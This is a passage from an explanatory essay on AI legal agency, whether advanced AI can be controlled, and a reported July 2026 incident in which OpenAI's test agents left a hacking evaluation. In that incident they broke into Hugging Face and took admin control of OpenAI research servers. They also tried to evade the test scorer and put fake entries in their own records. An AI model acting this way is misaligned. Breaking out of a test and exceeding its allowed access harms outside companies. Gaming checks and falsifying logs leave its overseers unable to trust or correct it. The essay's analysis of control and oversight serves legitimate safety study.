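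|---|---|---|
| Moral, individual, human | An ordinary adult | Conventional |
| Legal, individual, human | An adult who signs a contract | Conventional |
| Legal, collective, non-human | A corporation that owns property | Conventional |
| Moral, collective, human | A nation blamed for an atrocity | Contested |
| Legal, collective, human | Joint authors liable for libel | Contested |
| Moral, collective, non-human | A corporation blamed for its conduct | Contested |
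| Legal, individual, non-human | An animal, or perhaps an AI system | Controversial |
| Moral, individual, non-human | An AI system with moral duties | Controversial |

Moral agency depends on what goes on inside the agent, above all on whether it acts from intentions and reasons. Legal agency is the capacity to create rights and duties through one's own actions, as a buyer does by signing a contract. It requires more than legal personhood, which is only the status of being able to hold rights and duties. A newborn baby is a legal person and can inherit a house, but has almost no legal agency and cannot sell it.

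Fourie mainly argues that an AI system could be a legal agent without being a moral one. The law already does something similar for companies. The philosopher Manuel Velasquez, whom Fourie discusses, argues that only individual people literally have intentions, but that the legal system often treats a group as if it had them. A court could treat an AI agent the same way without deciding whether it has a mind.

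Fourie wants this only in addition to the developers' responsibility. That condition matters because companies have an obvious motive to drop it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had given a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline denied responsibility, and the Canadian tribunal took it to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and made the airline pay. If the chatbot had been a legal agent and the only one answerable, the customer would have had no one to collect the money from, because the program had none.

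If the extra layer leaves everyone else's liability in place, it is unclear what the victim gains. The law could require each AI agent to have its own fund or insurance, so that there would be something to collect, but it could also require the developer to carry insurance, as the licence for a tiger requires of its keeper. The difficulty of tracing an action to a human decision doesn't call for a new legal agent either. A tiger's keeper is liable for its bite even if no one can trace the bite to a decision the keeper made.

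Legal agency might be more useful for punishment than for compensation, but Fourie leaves open how anyone would punish an AI system. The company might end up paying any fine. Fourie replies that sanctions need not become the company's liability, since employees remain legal agents while they work for somebody else. But an employee has wages to lose and can go to prison. A court could order the deletion of an AI agent, but that would not require legal agency, as the example of the dog shows. If the agent has escaped, the court cannot enforce the order until someone regains control of it. Fourie acknowledges a version of this problem, noting that the systems that seem to need the new status are the ones whose behaviour people struggle to detect and steer.

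### Machines that could refuse

Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, thinks people should avoid these questions by not developing any AI that can reflect on itself. Zhao (2019) argues that the danger comes from self-consciousness rather than capability. An AI that could reflect on its own system would know how to remake it with new rules. If it could also invent a language as powerful as human language, it could do whatever it wanted. Such a machine would be more like a child than a tiger, because it could say no to people for reasons of its own.

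Zhao also thinks that AI would be most dangerous if it learned human desires, emotions and values, which he sees as the source of all hostility. Most AI companies try to make their models share human values, which Zhao says "may very well be a suicidal mistake" (quoted in Bertrand, 2026, *What's left for us after AI?*). Some other Chinese philosophers disagree with him and think that only a conscious machine could take on human values by dealing with people.

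One of Zhao's safeguards is harsher than anything in animal law. In *The Bostrom of China?*, Ding reports that Zhao proposes putting a kind of bomb inside the AI system that would destroy it if it tried to modify its own programming. Nobody would then have to find the system after it escaped. But the bomb would have to work against a machine clever enough to look for it, and it would go off even if the machine was only fixing a harmless error. Zhao also wants abundant energy, so that people and machines need not compete for it, and a new political system for the whole world.

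Zhao has to draw the line at self-reflection, because banning every machine that can refuse an order would be a mistake. Nyholm borrows an example from Yampolskiy in which a passenger in a self-driving car on a motorway tells it to stop. A good car would refuse, or at least find somewhere to pull over, rather than stop in traffic. AI models also refuse to help with many crimes because their developers trained them to. In both cases the machine refuses one person's request because other people wanted it to, and its makers can still change it. An escaped agent refuses orders from everyone, including the people entitled to correct it.

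It is hard to tell when an AI has crossed Zhao's line into self-consciousness. A model can already describe its own behaviour, and AI agents can write software that alters AI systems, but neither ability shows that a system is conscious. And if Zhao is wrong about where the danger lies, a ban on self-conscious AI would not prevent it, because the coffee robot could disable its off switch without being conscious.

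### Discarding something that may have interests

A self-conscious machine might have interests. If it did, deleting it would need more justification than deleting a spreadsheet. Nyholm thinks this unlikely but grants that robots with humanlike minds could be owed the same moral consideration as people.

Destroying an escaped AI system could be justified even if it had interests. Dogs have interests, and courts still order dangerous ones destroyed, but a decent owner does not have a dog destroyed if a muzzle would prevent the harm. If the system were more like a person, the standard would be much higher. Police may shoot a gunman to save the people he is about to kill, but nobody may shoot a person just for running away.

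If AI systems have interests, the purpose argument cannot justify deleting one just because it no longer serves its makers' ends. A dog that fails its training as a guide dog usually goes to live with a family, and it would be deeply wrong to kill it for failing. The risk argument would still justify destroying an AI system, but only if the system threatened very serious harm and people had ruled out anything milder.

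People can switch off an AI system and keep its weights, a milder option than deletion that does not exist for dogs. Anthropic has promised to do this with models it retires. Storage harms the system less than deletion would, if it harms it at all, but it leaves a dangerous file that someone could steal. An escaped system, unlike a dog, could also copy itself onto a thousand computers. If people then deleted 999 copies and stored the last one, they might have killed 999 individuals or none.

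It would be easier not to get into this position. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) recommends against intentionally building conscious AI, partly because the AI might suffer and partly because of the danger to people. It would also be hard to return to a world without conscious AI except by some kind of violence. In a 2023 survey that the paper cites, 61.5 per cent of US adults supported banning the development of sentient AI, though not necessarily for these reasons, up from 57.7 per cent in 2021.

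A good objection to this is that the mere possibility that people may one day have to confine or destroy a creature isn't enough reason not to create it, especially if its life would probably be good. People have children knowing that they will disobey and that a few will grow up to be dangerous and go to prison. They breed dogs knowing that courts will order some destroyed. Hardly anyone concludes that people should stop having children or breeding dogs.

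The reason not to build a system gets stronger as it becomes more likely that the developer will have to delete it. A breeder who produces dogs so savage that most have to be put down has done something wrong, even if each destruction order was justified. A developer would also do wrong if it built a system that probably had interests and that it did not expect to be able to control. Being right to delete the system later would not excuse the developer, because not building it would have harmed nobody.

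That argument does not apply to a developer who has good reason to think that its system has no interests, or that it can keep control of the system without mistreating it. A developer who thinks its system has no interests may still endanger other people by letting it escape. If the developer relies instead on humane control, it has to show that control is possible, which some researchers claim to have disproved for advanced AI.

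## Attempts to prove that advanced AI cannot be controlled

The best-known attempt to prove that people cannot control advanced AI relies on a result about ordinary computer programs that Alan Turing proved in 1936. The attempted proof is valid, but it rules out a perfect method for checking every possible program, whereas a developer only needs to control the system it is building.

### Why nobody can check every program

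Some programs finish and others run for ever, and it is often, but not always, easy to tell which will happen. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards for one that is not the sum of two primes. If it finds one, it opens a safe. Mathematicians know of no such number below 4 × 10^18, but they have not proved that none exists, so nobody knows whether the program will ever open the safe.

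The halting problem is to find a single method that correctly determines, in a finite time, whether any given program will stop on a given input. Turing showed that no such method exists. Suppose a program called Checker could do this. A programmer could then write a second program, Contrary, that runs Checker on Contrary's own code, then runs forever if Checker predicts that Contrary will stop and stops if Checker predicts that it will run forever. Checker is wrong about Contrary either way, so no checker can be right about every program.

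Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, extend this result from stopping to harm.

1. Suppose there is a perfect harm-checker. Given any program and input, it always works out correctly whether running the program will harm people.
2. Take any program whose halting is in question. Build a larger program that first runs this one, sealed off from the outside world, and then runs a routine that harms people.
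3. The larger program reaches the harmful routine only if the first program stops. It therefore does harm if the first program stops, and otherwise does none.
4. So the harm-checker's verdict on the larger program also reveals whether the first program stops.
5. Since this works for any program, the harm-checker would solve the halting problem. Nothing can do that, so there is no perfect harm-checker.

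Alfonseca and colleagues use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical agent far more intelligent than the most gifted people. To apply their theorem to such an agent, they assume that it could run any program a computer can run and that at least one of its possible actions would harm people. Both assumptions are plausible, but they also hold for an ordinary laptop connected to something dangerous. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think a superintelligence would be harder to control than such a laptop.

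Alfonseca and colleagues come close to conceding this. They point out that people use smartphones every day without any proof that opening an app won't start a nuclear war. They reasonably doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, but their doubt comes from what such a machine might be able to do and would be just as strong without the theorem.

Alfonseca and colleagues define containment so that a control strategy must stop any program that would harm people and let every other program run. The first requirement is easy to meet by refusing to run anything. The theorem shows only that no strategy can meet both requirements perfectly for every program. They conclude that people would have to accept some rate of error, however small. But all the errors could be refusals to run harmless programs.

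### What a developer can still check

A developer can sometimes prove that a particular program is safe. Kang and Kim (2026) explain in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* how a short proof can cover infinitely many possible runs. The usual method is to find a property that holds when the program starts, that every step preserves, and that rules out the accident. At a crossroads, for instance, a programmer can show that one direction has a red light when the system starts, and that no step turns a light green unless the other is red. The two directions therefore never have green lights at the same time, and the programmer doesn't have to check every possible sequence of lights. Engineers have used such methods to verify an operating system's core and a compiler, which translates code into a form a machine can run.

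Even then, four things can go wrong, according to Kang and Kim. The software that checks the proof may be faulty, the mathematical theory behind it may be inconsistent, the formal definition of safety may not match what people mean by it, and the real system may differ from the one in the proof. The first has already happened. In 2026 the developers of Lean, a widely used proof checker, fixed several faults, one of which an OpenAI agent had used to derive a false statement. The fourth would happen if, for example, an electrician connected the traffic lights the wrong way round.

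The third is probably the hardest for AI. Two green lights are easy to define, but nobody has a formal definition of harming people. An AI agent could do serious damage with an email that would be harmless if sent to someone else. Alfonseca and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming that the harmful routine is explicit.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, propose getting round the halting problem by building a system from parts already known to be safe, instead of checking an arbitrary system. A simple neural network performs a fixed number of calculations and then stops, so a developer could in principle test it on every possible input. In practice there are too many inputs, since one of only 100 bits has about 10^30 possible values. Melo and colleagues therefore suggest adding a judge, a program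 that examines each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless one.

AI agents make this harder because they run a model repeatedly in a loop and may never produce a final output for the judge to examine. The proposed remedy is a counter that forces the agent to stop after a set number of steps. Melo and colleagues accept that stopping an agent does not make it well behaved, and that the main practical difficulty is defining the judge. An agent could also do damage before the counter runs out, or start another program that keeps running afterwards. The judge would therefore have to examine every action, and the counter would have to cover everything the agent starts.

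A third option is to use a checker that rejects anything it cannot prove safe. Some operating systems already do this with small programs that extend their core. However, such a checker also rejects some safe programs. Pérez-Acle tested a simple rule on small artificial machines, rejecting any machine that contained the forbidden action at all. The rule accepted no dangerous machines, but it accepted only 71.9 per cent of the safe machines with three internal states and 47.3 per cent of those with five.

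Time limits also help, but only partly. If a program may run for only an hour, a checker can run it in isolation for an hour and watch what it does. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker can always be right and also be much faster than that. This hardly matters for most programs. Among 2.2 million randomly generated programs, about 1.6 per cent were unsafe, and a test of 128 steps caught all the unsafe ones it could be scored on. But Pérez-Acle also wrote programs that, like Contrary, run the checker and do the opposite of what it predicts. Every checker that took a shortcut was wrong about the program written against it, at every time limit tried.

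Alfonseca and colleagues object that these methods suit restricted tasks such as train scheduling, but not a machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change. They may be right, but this is an engineering judgement that they have not proved. People also do not have to verify everything such a machine might think. Verifying a barrier that blocks certain actions could be enough. However, Kang and Kim warn that a barrier can stop only what passes through it, so somebody has to show that there is no other way out.

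### Systems that rewrite themselves

In the main formal reply to Melo and colleagues, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) accepts that people can verify one fixed system, at least in principle, but argues that the guarantee may not hold once the system rewrites itself. No general method can determine from the current version whether the next one will still be safe. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting guarantee, and that such a system would no longer be general. A second AI supervising the first would not help, because someone would have to verify the supervisor too.

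*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) shows a related result, that no general procedure can certify that a change to an AI agent is an improvement. It uses the same trick as Contrary, constructing a change that is good if the procedure rejects it and bad if the procedure accepts it.

These results are a good answer to Melo and colleagues if a system may rewrite itself without restriction. But a developer could refuse any new version that does not come with a proof that it is still safe, as the cautious checker does with programs. Gumbau Mezquita argues that every such measure sacrifices generality, speed or an exact guarantee. So people cannot have both unlimited self-modification and guaranteed safety. That is a reason to forbid a system from altering itself without permission, which is perhaps the most useful practical lesson of these proofs.

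*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) proves that an AI system that is accurate and trusted, in a strict formal sense, cannot solve some problems that people can provably solve. This is another trade-off, and people might be happy to accept it. *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (2025) makes the stronger claim that misalignment is inevitable because powerful AI is unpredictable, and recommends having many competing AI systems that keep one another in check. But unpredictable behaviour can still be aligned, just as a doctor's diagnosis can surprise her patient and still be what the patient needs.

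### Four ways to stop a car

In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) makes a broader case that advanced AI cannot be controlled. He concentrates on the hardest kind of system to control, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and grants that people can fully control a program that plays noughts and crosses. He distinguishes four kinds of control, using the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop.

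- **Explicit control:** the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway.
- **Implicit control:** the car stops at the first safe place, perhaps on the hard shoulder.
- **Aligned control:** the car infers that the passenger probably needs a toilet, and drives to the next rest stop.
- **Delegated control:** the car doesn't wait for an order. It stops at a gym because it believes the passenger would benefit from a workout.

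Yampolskiy argues that none of these provides both safety and control. Explicit control is unsafe because people give foolish or malicious orders. Delegated control leaves the machine in charge, and the two kinds in between trade some safety for some control without guaranteeing either.

But a passenger loses very little control when the car stops on the hard shoulder. If control means reliably achieving one's goals, as Chin and colleagues hold, implicit control gives the passenger more of it than explicit control does, since most people who ask a car to stop also want to survive. The loss is serious when the passenger can no longer overrule the car. That can happen under delegated control, but a car can interpret an order sensibly and still be overruled.

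Yampolskiy also offers a proof that explicit control is impossible. Suppose someone orders an AI system to disobey. Obeying the order would mean disobeying it, and disobeying it would mean obeying. This shows that nothing can carry out a contradictory order. Soldiers can't carry one out either, but that doesn't mean generals have no control over their armies.

A second proof is that no person could predict every decision of a superintelligence, because anyone who could would be as intelligent as the machine, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence. However, control rarely requires predicting every decision. A weak chess player cannot predict a champion's moves, but can predict that the champion will win and will move her bishops diagonally.

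Yampolskiy's objection to delegated control is stronger. Some researchers have proposed that an AI system should do what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Yampolskiy replies that these improved people would not be us, and that a machine serving them might override what actual people want. People who trust the machine's judgement may not mind, but they have still given up control.

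Yampolskiy also argues less formally that every security system eventually fails, and that a defender has to close every gap while an attacker needs only one. These are good reasons to expect control to be difficult, but they do not show that every possible design would fail. Yampolskiy quotes a warning from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, that calling friendly AI impossible is a claim about every possible design, which a single counterexample would refute.

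### Who has to prove what

Yampolskiy places the burden of proof on those who claim that people can control advanced AI, because computer scientists normally check that a problem can be solved before they invest in solving it. In *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette* (2023), he and the lawyer Tam Hunt apply this to companies, arguing that they should have to show that their AI products are safe, rather than the public having to show that the products are dangerous.

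In an argument, people who say that control is impossible bear the same burden of proof as people who say it is possible. The lack of a proof so far is weak evidence either way. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, whom Yampolskiy quotes, says that early failures to solve a problem are little evidence of how hard it is, unless they produce a proof that solving it is impossible.

Yampolskiy is right about the second burden, which applies to people who expose others to danger. A developer chooses to build the system, expects to profit from it and knows more about it than anyone else. Other people bear much of the risk without having agreed to it. Similarly, a council can refuse someone a licence to keep a tiger without requiring the neighbours to prove that it will escape.

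But if Yampolskiy is also right that control is impossible, no developer could ever meet the demand for proof, so it would amount to a permanent ban on superintelligence. Such a ban may be justified, but its supporters should argue openly that the risk is too great instead of setting a test they believe nobody can pass. Developers might be able to meet a demand for strong evidence, and the impossibility proofs do not show otherwise. Proposed prohibitions that would end once scientists broadly agree that control is possible require only strong evidence.

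Yampolskiy's recommendations are more moderate than his conclusion. He favours more safety research, would consider limited moratoriums and partial bans, and suggests combining many narrow AI systems instead of building one general system. He accepts that effort can make AI safer, even if never completely safe. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that, where human existence is at stake, "there is no such thing as partial safety". Reducing the chance of extinction from 10 per cent to 1 per cent would be an enormous improvement.

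### The doomed climber

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, argue that making AI safer could be harmful. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet off the ground and asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will not prevent the fall, but will let her climb higher first, so giving it to her may turn a broken ankle into a death. They argue that safety measures could likewise delay AI's failure until it is more powerful and does more harm.

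1. An AI system will certainly fail at some point, where a failure means an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures postpone the first failure, so we should expect AI to be more powerful when it happens.
4. People should not do something if they expect it to make things worse.
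5. So people should not make AI safer.

Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle and invite readers to say which premise is false. They do not oppose safety measures in general. Sterilising surgical instruments, for example, does not make them more dangerous over time.

The argument depends mostly on its first premise. If a safeguard cut the chance of failure from 50 per cent to 5 per cent but doubled the damage from a failure, the expected damage would still fall by four-fifths. Such a safeguard looks harmful only if failure is nearly certain with or without it.

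Cappelen and colleagues defend near-certainty by pointing out that safety always depends on fallible people and equipment, and that preventing harm takes precision that causing it does not. They also compare safety and danger to Superman and his enemy Lex Luthor, who both keep growing stronger. Even if Superman is usually ahead, one lapse could be disastrous, and a later lapse would be worse.

Failure is certain in the long run only if the yearly risk does not shrink fast enough. If the risk were 1 per cent in the first year and halved every year after that, the total risk would never exceed 2 per cent, however long people used AI. The risk may well not shrink that fast, because people make mistakes. But even a constant risk of 0.1 per cent a year would leave about a 37 per cent chance of no failure in a thousand years. Anyone who calls failure certain should say when they expect it, because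 centuries of benefits before a disaster would matter too.

The second premise measures how bad things will be by the first failure, which can be misleading. Cappelen and colleagues give the example of a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, when only the village can be saved. Saving the village means that the first successful attack is the much worse one on the town, but it is obviously the right thing to do. They reply that AI differs because nobody can be sure the later disasters will happen, and because a small early disaster might lead people to prevent a larger one. But people may also learn little from a small disaster and keep developing more powerful AI. The argument needs evidence about which is more likely.

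The third premise is true of some safety measures but not others. A technique that makes an AI agent reliable enough to sell may bring in money for building a more powerful one. But a test result that leads a developer to stop, or a legal limit on how powerful a system may be, keeps AI less powerful. Cappelen and colleagues, who compare AI development to a climb, allow for a mixed case in which handles fixed to the rock make climbing easier but also give the climber something to grab as she falls.

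The fourth premise seems hard to deny, and Cappelen and colleagues think denying it would be desperate. Still, a company that left out a safeguard so that 10,000 people would die early, instead of more people later, would find that choice hard to justify to the families of the 10,000. Most people think there are limits on whom one may sacrifice to improve the expected result, though they disagree about where those limits are when the numbers are very large.

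Even if all four premises were true, getting the climber down would be better than withholding the chalk. Cappelen and colleagues mention a ban on certain AI research as one possible consequence of their argument. The argument gives developers no reason to build unsafe systems. It is most useful as a warning to those who justify building more powerful AI by pointing to their safety work. They need to show that this work reduces danger by more than the extra power adds.

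### What evidence could be enough

Regulators of other dangerous technologies do not ask for proof that nothing can go wrong. American and European guidance on airliners allows a catastrophic system failure only if it is expected no more than about once in a billion flight hours. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guideline for serious damage to a reactor's fuel is less than once in 10,000 years of operation. Drug companies test a new medicine in stages, usually on larger and larger groups, and if its benefits are great enough, regulators may approve it knowing that it will harm a few patients.

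These standards allow very different amounts of risk, and how much to allow for AI depends partly on its benefits. But under each standard, the developer must provide evidence before general use, and the regulator can refuse approval. An AI developer could therefore meet its duty without a mathematical proof if it had evidence of similar quality.

Such evidence is difficult to get. To be 95 per cent confident from testing alone that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, engineers would need about three billion hours without a failure. Aircraft engineers instead combine parts whose failure rates they know. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only about once in 10 billion hours. This calculation works for parts such as pumps when one breaking does not make the other more likely to break. Two monitors watching an AI agent may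 not be independent, since an agent that finds a way past one can try the same method on the other. In Pérez-Acle's experiments, a short test caught the random programs but was useless against a program written to defeat it.

Evidence about AI therefore has to be reliable even if the system is trying to pass the test. A developer could show that the system lacks the abilities it would need to escape, or hire skilled attackers to try to break its containment from inside. It could also prove that a small, simple program will cut the system off from the network on command. The developer could begin with limited use, as with a new drug, and expand only as the evidence improved.

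This might well be enough for an agent that repairs software inside a closed network, but it would be far from enough for a superintelligence free to rewrite itself. Human attackers could not imitate its abilities, and each new version would make the earlier tests out of date. A developer who wants to build such a system cannot yet offer anything close to the evidence regulators require for an airliner.

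## The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, July 2026

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its AI agents' hacking ability, several hundred of them left the test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI took more than a week to realise that its own agents were responsible. The case is unusually well documented because OpenAI published an account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and let outside researchers read the agents' reasoning.

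### From a test to a break-in

The test, called ExploitGym, gives each agent a piece of software with a known flaw. The agent has to use that flaw to obtain a hidden string of characters, called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it ran them without some of the safeguards in its public products. It intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. There were 198 tasks, out of 898, that none of its models had ever solved, and many tasks were impossible.

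OpenAI had two months of warnings. On 12 May, during training, an agent that couldn't find a file left a note on an internal server that agents used to install software. Other agents found these notes and added their own, and the server became a message board. In late May, a team at OpenAI noticed the board and some forbidden internet use. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the board again, but the staff on call advised that nobody needed to stop the test, according to OpenAI's technical report. On 4 July, the agents' traffic crashed the server. OpenAI rebuilt it, which wiped the board, and resumed testing on 7 July.

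A day later the agents had a new board. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) use about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct what followed. Two of the three work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the other works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents used the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. The first message was a request for ideas from an agent that had worked out that its task was impossible.

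Within hours the agents could work out the flag for any task, and they could have got full marks by submitting it. But some had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they got the flag. The agents spent days trying to evade this check, which OpenAI's version did not have. One agent assigned work to hundreds of others. Some risked their own runs to gather information for the rest, and an organiser told one volunteer to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath".

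On 10 July an agent found working login details for Hugging Face left exposed online. The next day agents got into Hugging Face's servers, and others soon joined them, bringing the total to about 700. They ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found that they had also reached five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

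OpenAI did nothing to end this attack. Early on 12 July many of the agents, including all the main organisers, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but suspect that some outside process shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. KQED reports that it did so on its own, days before OpenAI connected the attack with its test.

On 19 July, agents also gained administrator control of a cluster of OpenAI's own research computers and obtained credentials stored there. Some of the agents active that day ran on a different unreleased model and regained access with keys that earlier agents had left behind. Another alert went off, and this time OpenAI stopped the test. By the next day it had evidence that its agents were behind the attack on Hugging Face, and it told the public on 21 July.

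### Disobedience or excessive obedience

OpenAI thinks the agents mainly wanted to cheat by finding solutions. Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, since many already had their flags. An AI system sorted the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It found that 97 wanted access to the scorer or information about it, 89 wanted solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 wanted to help other agents. The investigators had no time to check this classification carefully, but it suggests that most agents had both main motives, and either way they were trying to pass the test.

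The agents had instructions to use only the specified flaw and a warning that any other method would fail. An agent that took this literally would have tried the flaw, failed and given up. Their case therefore differs from that of Russell's coffee robot, which disables its off switch because nobody told it not to. Some of the agents also recognised that they were going too far. One described the attack in its reasoning as "arguably unauthorized" and still thought about the solution it might bring. Another stopped because it should not harm real systems, then carried on when a fellow agent posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

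But OpenAI's training had encouraged behaviour that differed from what the instructions asked for. During one of the training runs behind the main model, agents increasingly probed the systems around them for ways to cheat, and the training reinforced this. OpenAI had also trained the model to be persistent and to collaborate. Fourie's distinction between what an artefact's makers intend and what they actually build fits the case well, because the agents departed from what OpenAI wanted while behaving much as it had trained them to.

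This explanation works less well for the agents that sacrificed their own runs. Training had rewarded agents for succeeding at their tasks, and an agent that crashed its own run to benefit others would almost certainly fail at its task. OpenAI found that agents had adopted goals from one another, perhaps because it had taught them to work in teams. Fourie could correctly reply that these goals still came from outside the agent, but no person gave an agent the goal of wrecking its own run for the group.

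A few agents refused to take part. One wrote that the others' conduct was "clearly unethical" and left, and some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. Most of the agents ran the same model on the same kind of task, so knowing the purpose people had given an agent was not enough to predict what it would do.

### Which parts of control failed

According to Chin and colleagues, control requires goals that one can set and change, a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, enough capacity to deal with disturbances in time, and parts whose goals fit those of the whole. OpenAI could still change its own goals, and did so after 19 July when it put its research plans on hold.

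The loop failed in two ways. In May and June OpenAI detected the trouble but did not respond adequately. After 8 July it detected nothing for 11 days. It already had software that reads agents' reasoning and flags misbehaviour, but had not switched it on for these tests. OpenAI says the current version of this software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be a little generous, because the company has improved its monitoring with hindsight.

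OpenAI's capacity was too small for what it faced. It had prepared for agents working separately, not for hundreds that shared their discoveries, and when it closed one way out in early July, the agents found another within days. OpenAI was able to stop them once it tried, but it reacted too slowly, which was the greater problem. Hundreds of agents joined the attack within hours, while OpenAI's staff took days to understand what was happening. Staff now have 30 minutes to show that a severe alert is a false alarm, and they are supposed to pause the activity if they can't.

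The mismatch of goals lasted longest, from May at the latest until OpenAI shut the models down in late July. It resembled the case of the delivery driver who scans every barcode to earn his bonus and keeps the parcels. The agents also learned to falsify records of their own actions, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained fake entries. The fake entries that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious trials, meant to prepare for deceiving the scorer rather than people. But if the practice had spread, OpenAI would have been less able to tell what its agents were doing.

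Hugging Face regained control of its servers partly through its own work and partly because the organisers happened to stop. OpenAI deserves no credit for either. OpenAI regained control of its agents by stopping the tests on 19 July and then shutting down everything that used the same family of models. It reported on 23 July that the shutdown was complete, then found and shut down one more version on 29 July. OpenAI could do this because the models were on computers it controlled.

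The incident was clearly a loss of control in the broader sense. It was more serious than the Kiro outage because it harmed a company that had no part in the test. It did not meet the strict definition that Bengio and colleagues use, since regaining control was neither impossible nor extremely costly.

### What OpenAI did with the models

OpenAI had never meant to release the main model, which accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents involved. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model and of models derived from it. It then moved the weights into restricted storage, encrypted them and removed copies kept elsewhere. It has not reported deleting the weights, and has kept the option of bringing models back case by case under tighter restrictions.

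One reason to keep such a model is to study why it misbehaved. But Wijk and colleagues could not run it, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. While researchers can't run the model, OpenAI gets little benefit from keeping the weights, and anyone who stole them would have a model that has already broken into a company. It would make sense either to let a few researchers study the model under strict isolation or to delete it.

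The other agents in the attack ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on public sale. OpenAI kept selling it and has some justification for doing so, because the public version has safeguards that the tested version lacked. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that giving a model ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could cut its tendency to break into other systems more than a hundredfold.

A different model took part on 19 July. It belongs to the same family as Astra, which OpenAI has since released, but had different final training. After the incident, OpenAI restricted access to the model responsible for the break-in and paused the last stage of training on the models it was preparing for release. In late August its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold. OpenAI also began to reward later models for reporting that a task is broken, or for stopping safely, instead of trying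 ever riskier methods.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, arguing that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" given the company's poor security (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). He also accuses the company of deceiving the public about safety. According to Xinhua, he alleges that the company admitted to investigators that agents had escaped its control more than 80 times in tests, though it had told the public about only 27 of these cases. Part of that gap could come from different definitions of losing control, which is another reason to prefer a graded scale.

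OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit seems to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI developer has identified. He pointed to the reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

No court has ruled on the claims. A harm usually counts as foreseeable if someone could have expected harm of that general kind, and Bonta has good evidence that OpenAI could have. Its staff had seen agents communicating and reaching the internet weeks before the attack, and the company now says that some early signals should have led to a quicker response. Probably nobody could have foreseen the agents' exact route, which depended on previously unknown flaws, but foreseeability does not usually require that. Pusateri's reply may be a fair complaint about unequal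 treatment, but it does not show that the harm was unforeseeable, because if every major developer has identified the danger, OpenAI could have foreseen it.

In California's lawsuit, Bonta asks a judge to order OpenAI to end the practices he calls unlawful and give up any profits from them. He also seeks penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and the company it oversees. Even 1,000 proven violations by each would bring only $5 million in penalties, so the orders matter more than the fines. None of the remedies that Xinhua lists would require OpenAI to delete a model or forbid it to build a stronger one.

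### Why evaluators still judge the risk low

In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report concluding that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its own models was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that conclusion for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They considered the evidence far from adequate to rule out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would show it if the risk were higher. Their review was fairly light and based only on the risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed it, but removed nothing.

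The reason the risk is low matters as much as the estimate. A kitten in a cardboard box endangers nobody because it is a kitten, and the same box would not hold a tiger. If the risk from AI models is low mainly because they are weak, the estimate will stop being reassuring as they improve, and their developers are working hard to improve them. One limitation listed in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that the relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

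The margin appears to be shrinking. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that automates research.

The attack on Hugging Face does not refute these judgements, which concern another company's models and much greater harm. Seven hundred agents working for days carried out a serious break-in, but the harm was far less than a catastrophe. The incident supports METR's doubts about safeguards, because a leading developer had effective monitoring but left it off where it was most needed.

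### What the incident shows about stronger systems

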